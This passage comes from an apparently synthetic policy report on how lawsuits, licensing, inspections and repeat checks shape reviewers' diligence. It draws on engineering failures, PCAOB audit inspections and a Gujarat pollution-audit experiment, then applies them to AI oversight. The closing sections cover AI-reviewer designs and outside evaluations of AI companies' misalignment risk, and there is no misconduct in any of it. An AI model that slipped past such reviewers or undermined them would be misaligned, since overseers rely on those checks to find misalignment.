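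This punishment was severe, but it came late. The court ruled almost nine years after GCE stamped the shop drawings, and the board acted only after 114 people had died. According to Texas A&M University, both men went on to practise in other states after losing their Missouri licences.

The court treated GCE's failure to follow its own checking policy as evidence of negligence. Rechtien concludes that having a policy and ignoring it may be worse than having none. The ruling could lead firms to do the checks they promise, but it may also have the unintended effect of leading them to promise fewer.

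### The Florida footbridge

On 15 March 2018, a 174-foot section of an unfinished concrete footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a busy road, killing six people. The NTSB blamed the collapse on the designer, FIGG, which had miscalculated both the strength of a joint near the bridge's north end and the load on it. It also found that the independent reviewer, Louis Berger, had contributed by failing to catch the errors.

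NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) covers the review from the first bid to the last sealed letter. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices as the reviewer, so it had not budgeted for an outside one. In June 2016 the Florida Department of Transportation told it to hire a separate firm. Louis Berger bid $110,000 for a "very thorough scope", and two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned that a lower fee might mean less effort. A day later it accepted $61,000 for the same scope and cut the time from ten weeks to seven.

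The fee had fallen by 45% and the time by 30%, and the work shrank too:

| What the state or the contract required | What happened |
|---|---|
| A firm with at least three engineers who each had five years' experience of designing complex concrete bridges | The state had rejected Louis Berger's application in 2013 because it lacked such engineers |
| Analysis of the bridge at each stage of construction | Louis Berger analysed only the finished bridge |
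| Analysis of the joints, which was part of Louis Berger's original bid | Louis Berger left it out |
| A list of the reviewer's comments when the plans were 90% complete | The state let FIGG submit the plans for the main structure without it |
| A sealed letter certifying the final plans | Louis Berger sealed three, one each for the foundations, the supports and the main structure |

Louis Berger's engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that he and FIGG had not agreed on the budget and time for it. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had changed the written scope. The engineer still certified in the sealed letters that the plans had been verified by an independent review and complied with state and federal requirements.

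The state's rules made the omission easier. Its manual called for a comprehensive review but did not specifically require a check of every joint. The NTSB thinks the collapse might not have happened if the manual had required this and a qualified firm had done it. The state's website also mistakenly listed Louis Berger as qualified. FIGG could have asked for the official letter of qualification, and the state could have checked its own records, but neither did.

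As with careless audits, most incomplete reviews are never discovered, because most designs are sound. Sealing the design put the engineer at personal risk, but he still did not insist on a full analysis or refuse to sign. It's also possible that he believed the joints were safe and saw little risk in leaving them out of the analysis.

Large cracks then appeared in the joint, some of them 40 times wider than engineers usually accept in reinforced concrete. FIGG decided to retighten the steel rods inside one of the bridge's diagonal supports to the tension they had when a transporter moved the span into place. A design change would have needed a new seal and another independent review, but FIGG did without them because it reasoned that it was only returning the bridge to an earlier condition. The bridge fell just after workers had retightened the rods. The firm overseeing construction later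 said that someone had requested a peer review at a meeting that morning. The NTSB concluded that the work did change the design and that another firm should have reviewed it first.

### The Merrimack Valley gas explosions

On 13 September 2018, high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network serving three Massachusetts communities. The fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

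Valves called regulators keep the pressure down in a network like this, measuring it through small pipes called sensing lines. Columbia Gas was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one, and the sensing lines were still attached to the old main when a crew disconnected it. As the pressure in the old main fell, the regulators opened fully to restore it and sent far too much gas into people's homes. The crew had followed its instructions, which left out the step of moving the sensing lines first.

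A field engineer had prepared the plans. He had about a year's experience when he joined the project and did not yet have enough to take the licensing exam. Three managers, two of them licensed engineers, approved his work. Neither licensed engineer was in responsible charge of the project, and all three managers told the NTSB they had not evaluated each step. One of the licensed engineers supervised nine other engineers and said he did not look at every step of every project.

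Staff also held at least two formal reviews to look for problems before construction. The construction leader signed the form three times, although he knew about the sensing lines and had emailed the department that maintained the regulators about moving them. That department was not required to sign the form and never did.

In November 2018 the NTSB argued that the company would probably have caught the omission if every department had reviewed the plans and a licensed engineer had sealed them. That combines two remedies, so it doesn't show how much the seal would have added. In its final report a year later, the NTSB named weak engineering management as the probable cause of the accident and poor protection against excess pressure as a contributing factor. It didn't list the missing seal as either, but it still recommended that 34 states end their licensing exemptions for gas projects.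 One of those states was Arkansas, which Walesh counts as having no such exemptions.

A seal could have helped by making one experienced person accountable for the whole plan. A manager who had to seal the work of nine engineers might have read it more closely, or might have just stamped it, as GCE did the Hyatt drawings. But the sensing lines did not appear on the drawings or digital maps that the field engineer used, so a licensed engineer working from the same documents could also have missed them. Requiring the regulator department to sign the plan seems the more direct remedy, since its staff knew where the lines were.

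Massachusetts changed its law within four months of the accident. *An Act Further Providing for the Safety of the Commonwealth's Natural Gas* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2018) took effect on 31 December and requires a licensed engineer's stamp on plans for gas work that could pose a material risk to public safety. The company keeps the stamped plans, and the state regulator can audit them. These audits could reveal careless stamping before anyone gets hurt, which the Missouri board did not manage to do.

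The regulator's draft rules, described in the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Order Adopting Final Regulations* (2021), required engineers who stamped plans to understand the particular company's pipes and procedures as well as gas systems in general. The plans had to put the steps in the right order, and engineers could not stamp generic plans reused from site to site. These details address the Merrimack error better than a requirement for a stamp alone. Gas companies asked to be able to seek exemptions for whole types of work, but the regulator said it would consider only specific cases.

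### Scope, fee, time and independence

In all three cases, the fatal fault lay outside what somebody had agreed to check, so more care within those limits would not have helped. The firm that investigated the Hyatt's roof had no duty to look at the walkways, Louis Berger did not analyse the joints, and the forms for the gas project did not include sensing lines.

Suppose a set of plans contains 100 serious faults, and a reviewer examines only the parts that contain 60 of them. If the reviewer catches 80% of the faults in those parts, they find 48. They would find 57 if greater care raised that rate to 95%, but 80 if they examined all the plans at the original rate. The threat of losing a licence may make a reviewer more careful, but the client often decides how much of the plans the reviewer examines.

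It is unclear how much the fee affected the review. The Florida engineer blamed the budget for what he left out, but he had an obvious reason to do so after the collapse, and nobody knows whether the firm that bid $85,000 would have analysed the joints. Either way, it was a problem that FIGG, the designer, chose the firm that would check its work and negotiated the price, much as a company chooses its own auditor. If the bridge's owner had hired the reviewer from a separate budget, FIGG could not have used the lower bids to push the fee down.

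More time would not have been enough either. GCE returned the Hyatt drawings in ten days and Louis Berger had seven weeks, but the gas project lasted more than two years and its reviewers still missed the fault. They all worked from the same incomplete set of plans. The gas station's two pressure regulators had a similar weakness. Each was meant to protect against the other's failure, but both relied on sensing lines attached to the same main, so they failed together.

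An independent reviewer therefore also needs independent information. Louis Berger was a separate company and built its own computer model, which should have exposed many errors in FIGG's calculations. But that model couldn't reveal a fault in a part of the bridge it didn't cover.

Late changes are another weak point. Havens altered the rods after GCE had issued its plans, and FIGG ordered the tightening of the Florida bridge's rods long after Louis Berger had sealed its last letter. A seal covers the design as it stood when it was sealed, so it protects people from later changes only if somebody recognises that the design has changed and sends it back for checking.

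### What disaster reports leave out

Investigators write long reports about bridges that fall, but not about those that a reviewer saved. Suppose that engineers check 10,000 designs, 200 of which contain a serious error, and catch 180 of the errors. If one of the remaining 20 designs then fails, the public record will contain only that one failed check, even though the checks caught 90% of the errors.

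The same problem affects arguments for wider licensing. In *Why PEs Matter*, the National Society of Professional Engineers, like Walesh, supports its case with a list of disasters, from a Texas school explosion that killed 300 people in 1937 to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An opponent could answer with a list of failed designs that licensed engineers had approved, starting with the Hyatt.

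A survey of many structural failures is better evidence than a few famous cases, because experts can estimate what share of the failures a further check could have caught. But the experts already know what went wrong, which makes almost any error look easy to find. They also see only the errors that got past the existing checks, and those errors may be harder to spot than most. A survey of failures also leaves out the sound designs that a stricter reviewer would have sent back.

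Experiments can avoid these problems. Researchers plant known errors in a set of drawings, ask engineers to find them, and count the misses and false alarms. They can also vary the fee, the time allowed or whether the engineer has to seal the result. The main drawback is that engineers who know they are being tested may look harder than usual. A wrong number is also easier to plant than a missing step like the one in the Merrimack Valley, so the results could make checking look more reliable than it is.

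New South Wales, in Australia, could provide evidence from ordinary buildings. A 2020 law there requires building designers to declare that their designs comply with the building code, whereas in New Zealand councils approve the plans themselves. Comparing defect surveys from before and soon after the law can't show whether the declarations work. Apartment blocks take years to design and build, and leaks and cracks can take years more to appear, so the later survey will include many buildings designed under the old rules. Owners and inspectors may also search harder for defects after a reform, which would raise the count even if new buildings were better. A fair test would compare the change in defects in New South Wales with the change in another Australian state (a difference-in-differences comparison), using buildings of the same age grouped by design date.

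## Do inspections and repeat checks work better than lawsuits?

Inspections and repeat checks probably work better than lawsuits, although few studies compare them directly. Audits seem to improve when American inspectors can examine them, and lawsuits seem to matter less to auditors under pressure from inspectors. The best evidence comes from an experiment in India, where pollution auditors filed far fewer false reports when the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. But the experiment changed several things at once. Inspection can also weaken, which may now be happening in the United States.

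### How an inspector differs from a court

A court usually gets involved only after someone has lost money or been hurt. An inspector can examine how a reviewer did a finished check before anyone knows whether it missed something. A careless auditor whose client's accounts happened to be right has little to fear from a court but can still fail an inspection. This matters because the small number of restatements after PCAOB inspections suggests that most poor audits do no visible harm.

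Inspections can also create a strong incentive with a much smaller penalty. In the earlier example, ten extra hours of checking cost $2,000 and one miss in ten led to a paid claim, so each claim had to cost the reviewer $1 million to make those hours worthwhile. If an inspector examined one file in twenty and always noticed when the ten hours were missing, a penalty of $40,000 would be enough. The penalty would also punish carelessness rather than bad luck, since a careful reviewer who missed a well-hidden fault would pass the inspection.

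This argument's weak point is its assumption that inspectors can recognise a careless check. Whether they can depends on what they get to see.

### A PCAOB inspection, step by step

The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describe how its staff inspect audit firms. They visit a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 companies, and most others at least once every three years. The inspectors choose which audits to review, and the firm cannot influence the choice. They pick some at random and others because they look risky, and they concentrate on the parts of an audit that are complex or where they often find problems.

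PCAOB inspectors read the auditors' working papers and interview the team. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm. If that doesn't satisfy them, they send the firm a written comment form, and the firm can reply before the PCAOB decides whether to include the problem in its report.

Part I.A of a PCAOB inspection report covers the most serious deficiencies, where the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The report identifies each client only by a letter, so investors can't tell whose audit was deficient. Criticisms of the firm's quality control go into a separate part, which stays secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. The firm can therefore protect its reputation by improving, but improving doesn't change a court judgment about an old audit. Inspectors can also refer a case to the PCAOB's enforcement division or to the SEC.

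A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they see only the auditor's records and what the company published. They have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

### Do inspections improve audits?

American companies offer few good comparisons, because the PCAOB inspects all their auditors. But foreign companies listed in the United States often use auditors from their own country, and some governments don't let the PCAOB inspect those auditors. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors that were open to inspection with auditors that were not, and found better audits where inspectors had access.

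Countries that refuse American inspectors may differ from others in other ways, but Lamoreaux found no observable difference between auditors in the two groups of countries before inspections began. Access for inspectors also made a difference whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. The measures of quality are a bigger concern. They included going-concern opinions and reports of weak internal controls, and auditors who fear an inspector could give more of both without checking any harder.

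Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality...?*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but whose auditors had other clients that were. The PCAOB has no authority over the audits of these companies. Even so, the audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. This suggests that audit firms did more than improve the files an inspector might read.

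Other studies also use the fact that inspections reached different auditors at different times. In a 2015 draft of *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff found that the accruals of foreign companies became more reliable after the PCAOB inspected their auditors. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) found that American share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures once inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Investors could trust the figures more without the figures being more accurate, and accruals did poorly in Rajgopal and colleagues' test of quality measures. Still, these studies use different companies and different outcomes, and they all suggest that inspections improve financial reporting.

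### Inspections and lawsuits together

*Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?* (Chen, Moul and Reffett, 2025) comes closest to comparing inspections with lawsuits. It uses 34,559 annual observations of audit clients from 2005 to 2019, and measures pressure from the regulator by the number of deficiencies inspectors had found and legal risk by the number of lawsuits. Each was linked to better audits, but lawsuits made less difference to auditors under heavy pressure from inspectors. Results were similar for fees, restatements and clients that reported suspiciously small profits.

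Suppose that lawsuits cut an auditor's error rate from 10% to 7% if inspectors have found little wrong, but only from 6% to 5% if they have found a lot. Both threats help, but each partly replaces the other. One reason may be that an auditor who has already fixed the obvious weaknesses has less left to improve. Another is that inspections are regular and lawsuits are rare. Chen and colleagues cite interviews and surveys, published as *PCAOB Inspections* (2019), in which auditors increasingly worried about the regulator rather than being sued.

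The study doesn't show whether inspections or lawsuits are the stronger threat, because one more inspection deficiency and one more lawsuit are not comparable amounts of pressure. Deficiencies and lawsuits also don't happen at random, and they overlap, since the statute in Justia's *2019 US Code* lets inspectors choose audits that are already the subject of a lawsuit.

American investors now rarely sue auditors, and when they do, they often rely on what inspectors have found. Weaker inspections could therefore reduce the threat of lawsuits too, rather than making lawsuits matter more, as we would expect if one could replace the other.

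### The PCAOB in 2026

An attempt in Congress to abolish the PCAOB failed in 2025, but the SEC has since replaced all but one of its board members. The board set a 2026 budget of $362.1 million and cut its members' pay by about half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). It planned for staff to fall from 864 to 817, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. In November 2026 the board approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, which the SEC still has to clear.

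The Big Four's inspection results have improved. In 2022 and 2023, inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025.

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits can have improved so quickly. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. Inspectors examined about 64 audits at each firm, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. The PCAOB published a study of the previous year's improvement but has not explained this one. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board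 to remove findings, but he admits that he is speculating because the law keeps the process secret.

He may be right to be suspicious, but his evidence doesn't rule out better audits or a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Restatements may eventually help settle the question, though it is too early to look for them because they typically come about two years after the misstated period begins. The deficiency rate, like a count of lawsuits, can fall because reviewers did better or because someone stopped looking as hard.

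The PCAOB also plans to change what its inspectors focus on. Its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, that inspectors draw conclusions about a whole firm from a non-statistical sample of audits. He wants them to examine mainly the firm's system of quality control and use individual audits to check whether it works. A new standard for those systems takes effect on 15 December, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

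A good system could improve every audit a firm does, including those that inspectors never read. But GCE had a sound policy for checking the Hyatt's connections and didn't follow it, so it matters a lot how many individual audits inspectors still read. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's enforcement staff will also concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That makes enforcement more like a lawsuit, since an auditor whose carelessness happened to do no harm would have less to fear.

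### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

PCAOB inspections do not change the basic problem that the company under audit pays the auditor. When Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, three former SEC chairmen argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, said they knew of no market where the party under audit did not hire the auditor directly. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test an alternative.

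Since 1996 Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the regulator. The rules set severe penalties for cheating. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

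Proper sampling and testing would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, but plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. A plant could shop around for a favourable report, so an auditor could win business by being known as lenient.

The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random and made four changes to their audits:

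| Change | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers picked the auditor, and the plant had to accept it |
| Central payment | A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover proper measurement |
| Repeat measurements | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks |
| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000 |

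Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, without using the results to judge the auditors. This showed how far each group's reports were from the truth:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just inside the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
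| Excess of "within the limit" results in auditors' reports over repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It didn't lead auditors to exaggerate pollution, since on average their reports were still slightly too favourable. Pay that depends on matching a second measurement doesn't reward excess caution, unlike lawsuits that punish only missed problems.

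In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them, so the result can't be due to better auditors volunteering for the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

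The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### Which change mattered most?

The experiment can't settle this, because every plant in the new system got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. There are some clues, though. Reported pollution at these plants fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised someone might check there too. Neither comparison was randomised,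 so other changes at the same time could be responsible.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part depended on the others. If only the pay had risen, auditors could have pocketed the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. With repeat measurements alone, auditors would still have wanted to seem lenient, because plants would still have hired them. With random assignment at the old price, auditors could not have afforded to do the work. This reasoning is convincing, and it means that copying only one part is unlikely to produce the 80% reduction.

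The reform mainly tackled dishonesty and skipped work, which are easier to fix with incentives than a lack of skill. Auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure smoke but often didn't do it. Changing who pays the fee would not make a radiologist better at telling a harmless shadow from a tumour.

### Checking the file or checking the facts

The engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again, whereas PCAOB inspectors mostly read the auditor's records. A firm can satisfy a reader with better paperwork, as the clinicians who wrote long notes tried to satisfy a future court. It is harder to fool someone who repeats the work, but repeating it is often expensive or impossible. Sampling a chimney again takes a day, while repeating the audit of a multinational company could take months. By then the company may also have changed, just as a plant's emissions can change between two visits.

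*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* discusses other reasons why inspections might not help. Inspectors don't choose all their audits at random, so correcting the problems they find may do little for the rest of a firm's work. Firms may also resist expensive corrections, because clients are more likely to leave when fees rise and opinions become more critical. Gujarat's reform removed this second problem by taking the choice of auditor away from the client. If the same were done for company audits, each new auditor would have to learn the client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

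Inspectors need supervision too, because they can be bribed or pressured. The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, which may have been too short for auditors to start bribing the engineers who repeated their measurements. In the United States, large audit firms have the money and the motive to lobby for a more lenient PCAOB, while the investors it protects are scattered and harder to organise. Courts are harder to weaken this way because a new administration can't replace most judges or cut court budgets within a year.

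Lawsuits also compensate people who lost money, which inspections cannot do, so there is a reason to keep both even if inspections turn out to be better at making reviewers careful. Measuring the difference would take an experiment like Gujarat's. Some reviewers would face more inspections, others would face larger penalties when a problem they missed comes to light, and someone would repeat the work of both groups to count the errors.

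## What can designers of AI oversight expect from copying these incentives?

Legal threats would probably do least for AI models that review other AI systems' work, because a model has no money or licence to lose. People who approve AI output can lose both, but mock jurors tend to blame doctors more for rejecting an AI's advice than for following it, which rewards agreeing with the AI rather than checking it carefully. Outside auditors of AI companies depend on those companies for access, and outsiders can't see most of their evidence. Researchers have barely tested these incentives on reviewers of AI, so most predictions are inferences from the older professions.

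### What designers want to borrow

Some designs for AI oversight split a task between two systems. One produces a plan, such as a change to a bank's software, and the other reviews it and either approves it or sends it back. A person may then sign off the result, and an outside organisation may examine how the arrangement works. As in audit and design review, a separate party checks the work.

Separating the two jobs doesn't ensure that the reviewer looks hard. Louis Berger was a separate company from the designer of the Florida footbridge, and it still left out the joints. Designers who want diligence as well as separation may therefore hope to copy the threats that professional reviewers face. The table below applies the steps of the deterrence model to three kinds of reviewer. Its entries are judgments, not measurements:

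| Link in the chain | Person who approves AI output | Outside auditor of an AI company | AI model as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone discovers the miss | If the harm is visible | Seldom, while the evidence is secret | Easily, if developers plant known errors |
| Someone traces it to the reviewer | Hard if the person and the AI agreed | Possible, but no agreed standard exists | Easy, from stored records |
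| The reviewer bears the loss | Partly, after insurance | Mostly through reputation | No |
| The reviewer can check better | If there is time | If the company gives access | Only if developers change it |

### Doctors who check an AI's prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added two other pilots, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

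Only the first stage lets a doctor stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. The first 500 patients are also too few to detect rare errors reliably. If the AI made a dangerous choice for one patient in 1,000, even perfect checking of the first 500 would have a 61% chance of finding no dangerous choices.

Utah gave Nolla relief from some state regulations but left the company open to lawsuits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI's output. It also allows auditors vetted by the state to validate the results using patient data with names removed. If the auditors independently repeat some of the AI's decisions, they could be a stronger check than the threat of a lawsuit, judging by the Gujarat experiment.

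Making the company liable puts pressure on whoever decides how much time the doctors get. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, that monthly fee would pay for about two minutes of checking. A doctor who personally feared a lawsuit might want longer, but the company would have to pay for it.

### Does accountability stop people deferring to the AI?

People often accept automated advice without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. In a classic experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces this bias. Participants worked with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid.

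That is encouraging, but a lawsuit differs from this kind of accountability in two ways. The participants knew they would have to answer for their work, whereas most doctors who miss something are never sued. And being accountable for accuracy discourages both misses and false alarms, while lawsuits mostly punish misses.

Lawsuits may even encourage reviewers to defer to AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Each participant read one of four versions, in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants blamed doctors less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly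 reduce blame.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, also describe the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. Their own trial concerns legal systems in which court-appointed experts, rather than jurors, decide liability.

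Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in radiology in 2025. Mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality more harshly if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too. This is partly fair, since ignoring a correct warning may be careless. But a jury doesn't see the many false alarms that the radiologist correctly dismissed.

Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them. Patients do best if the doctor overrules the AI every time, which leads to 40 errors, compared with 60 from following it. But if 20% of the errors made by overruling the AI lead to a claim, and only 10% of those made by following it do, overruling brings eight claims and following brings six. A doctor who wanted to avoid lawsuits would defer to the AI and make 20 more errors.

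The percentages are invented, and nobody has shown that real doctors behave this way. Still, hospitals may be strengthening the incentive. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently record the AI's findings on stored images. A patient's lawyer can then easily find a warning that the radiologist wrongly overruled, while the record may help the defence if the AI missed the tumour too.

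The law on who should pay is also unsettled. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* explains that traditional doctrine holds the clinician liable, but that courts may have to divide liability among clinicians, developers, manufacturers and healthcare organisations as systems become more autonomous. It adds that the cause of an error is harder to establish when nobody can see how a system reached its answer. Radiologists disagree too. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful AI outcome, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it.

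Currie and MacLeod's results on childbirth suggest that care improves when each party pays for its own mistakes. That is hard to arrange when a doctor and an AI decide together. It would be more practical to record the doctor's opinion before the doctor sees the AI's, so that a court or an inspector could see whether the doctor had really checked. This might also make doctors defer less to the AI, though it would take longer.

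### Proposals for auditing AI companies

A doctor who approves decisions sees them one at a time, whereas an outside auditor could examine how a company builds and tests its AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors assess the safety and security practices of leading AI companies, using information the companies don't publish. They describe four levels of assurance, from a short examination of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

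Some proposals offer protection from liability as a reward. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against some injury lawsuits. The threat of lawsuits would then have fallen mainly on developers without a certificate.

But a certificate with that much legal value gives a developer a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, as the plants in Gujarat did when they hired their own auditors. If the certifier then misses a fault, the victims may also find it harder to sue the developer. The state would need to repeat some of the certifiers' work to prevent this, since withdrawing approval after a disaster would probably come too late.

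### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the best recent example of an outside reviewer. In 2026 it published several reviews of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its largest assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. This arrangement mostly removes the financial pressure that makes auditors reluctant to upset a client, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see the evidence it reviews.

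In May, METR (2026) criticised the part of an Anthropic risk report that concluded there was very little risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk anyway. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

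METR did this careful work without any obvious threat of a lawsuit or a lost licence. A small nonprofit that chose this job may need only professional pride and concern about the risks to be careful, but commercial firms that enter the market for the fees may need more.

The next review shows how much a reviewer's work depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claims about misalignment, which means an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out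 misalignment".

A reviewer who sees only the company's account can find bad reasoning in it, but not facts the company left out. The managers who approved the gas project in Massachusetts had the same problem, because the sensing lines were missing from the plans.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. For an assessment published in November, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

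According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR, the reviewer, found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR received more access than it had expected.

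The access did reveal information that the public could not have known. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

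Pollution readings in Gujarat also tended to fall just below the legal limit. But a single figure just below a threshold is not evidence of manipulation, and Anthropic's private report acknowledged that the true factor might exceed two. Having someone else repeat the measurement would be more useful here than penalising errors, because so many estimates near a threshold are uncertain even when made honestly.

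### Who checks the auditor?

Outsiders can't easily tell how good METR's work was, so concern for its reputation gives METR less reason to be careful. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

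A confidential reader could help without giving secrets to competitors. PCAOB inspectors, similarly, read an audit firm's working papers but don't name its clients. A parliamentary committee may lack the technical staff to do this well, so a specialist inspectorate would probably be better.

METR also can't insist on being given access again. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, that some of them have social ties to the staff of AI companies, and that the free tokens it gets are worth a lot of money. Some of this is polemical, and METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't just do what Anthropic wants. But we can't tell from them what METR would have written if its access had been guaranteed.

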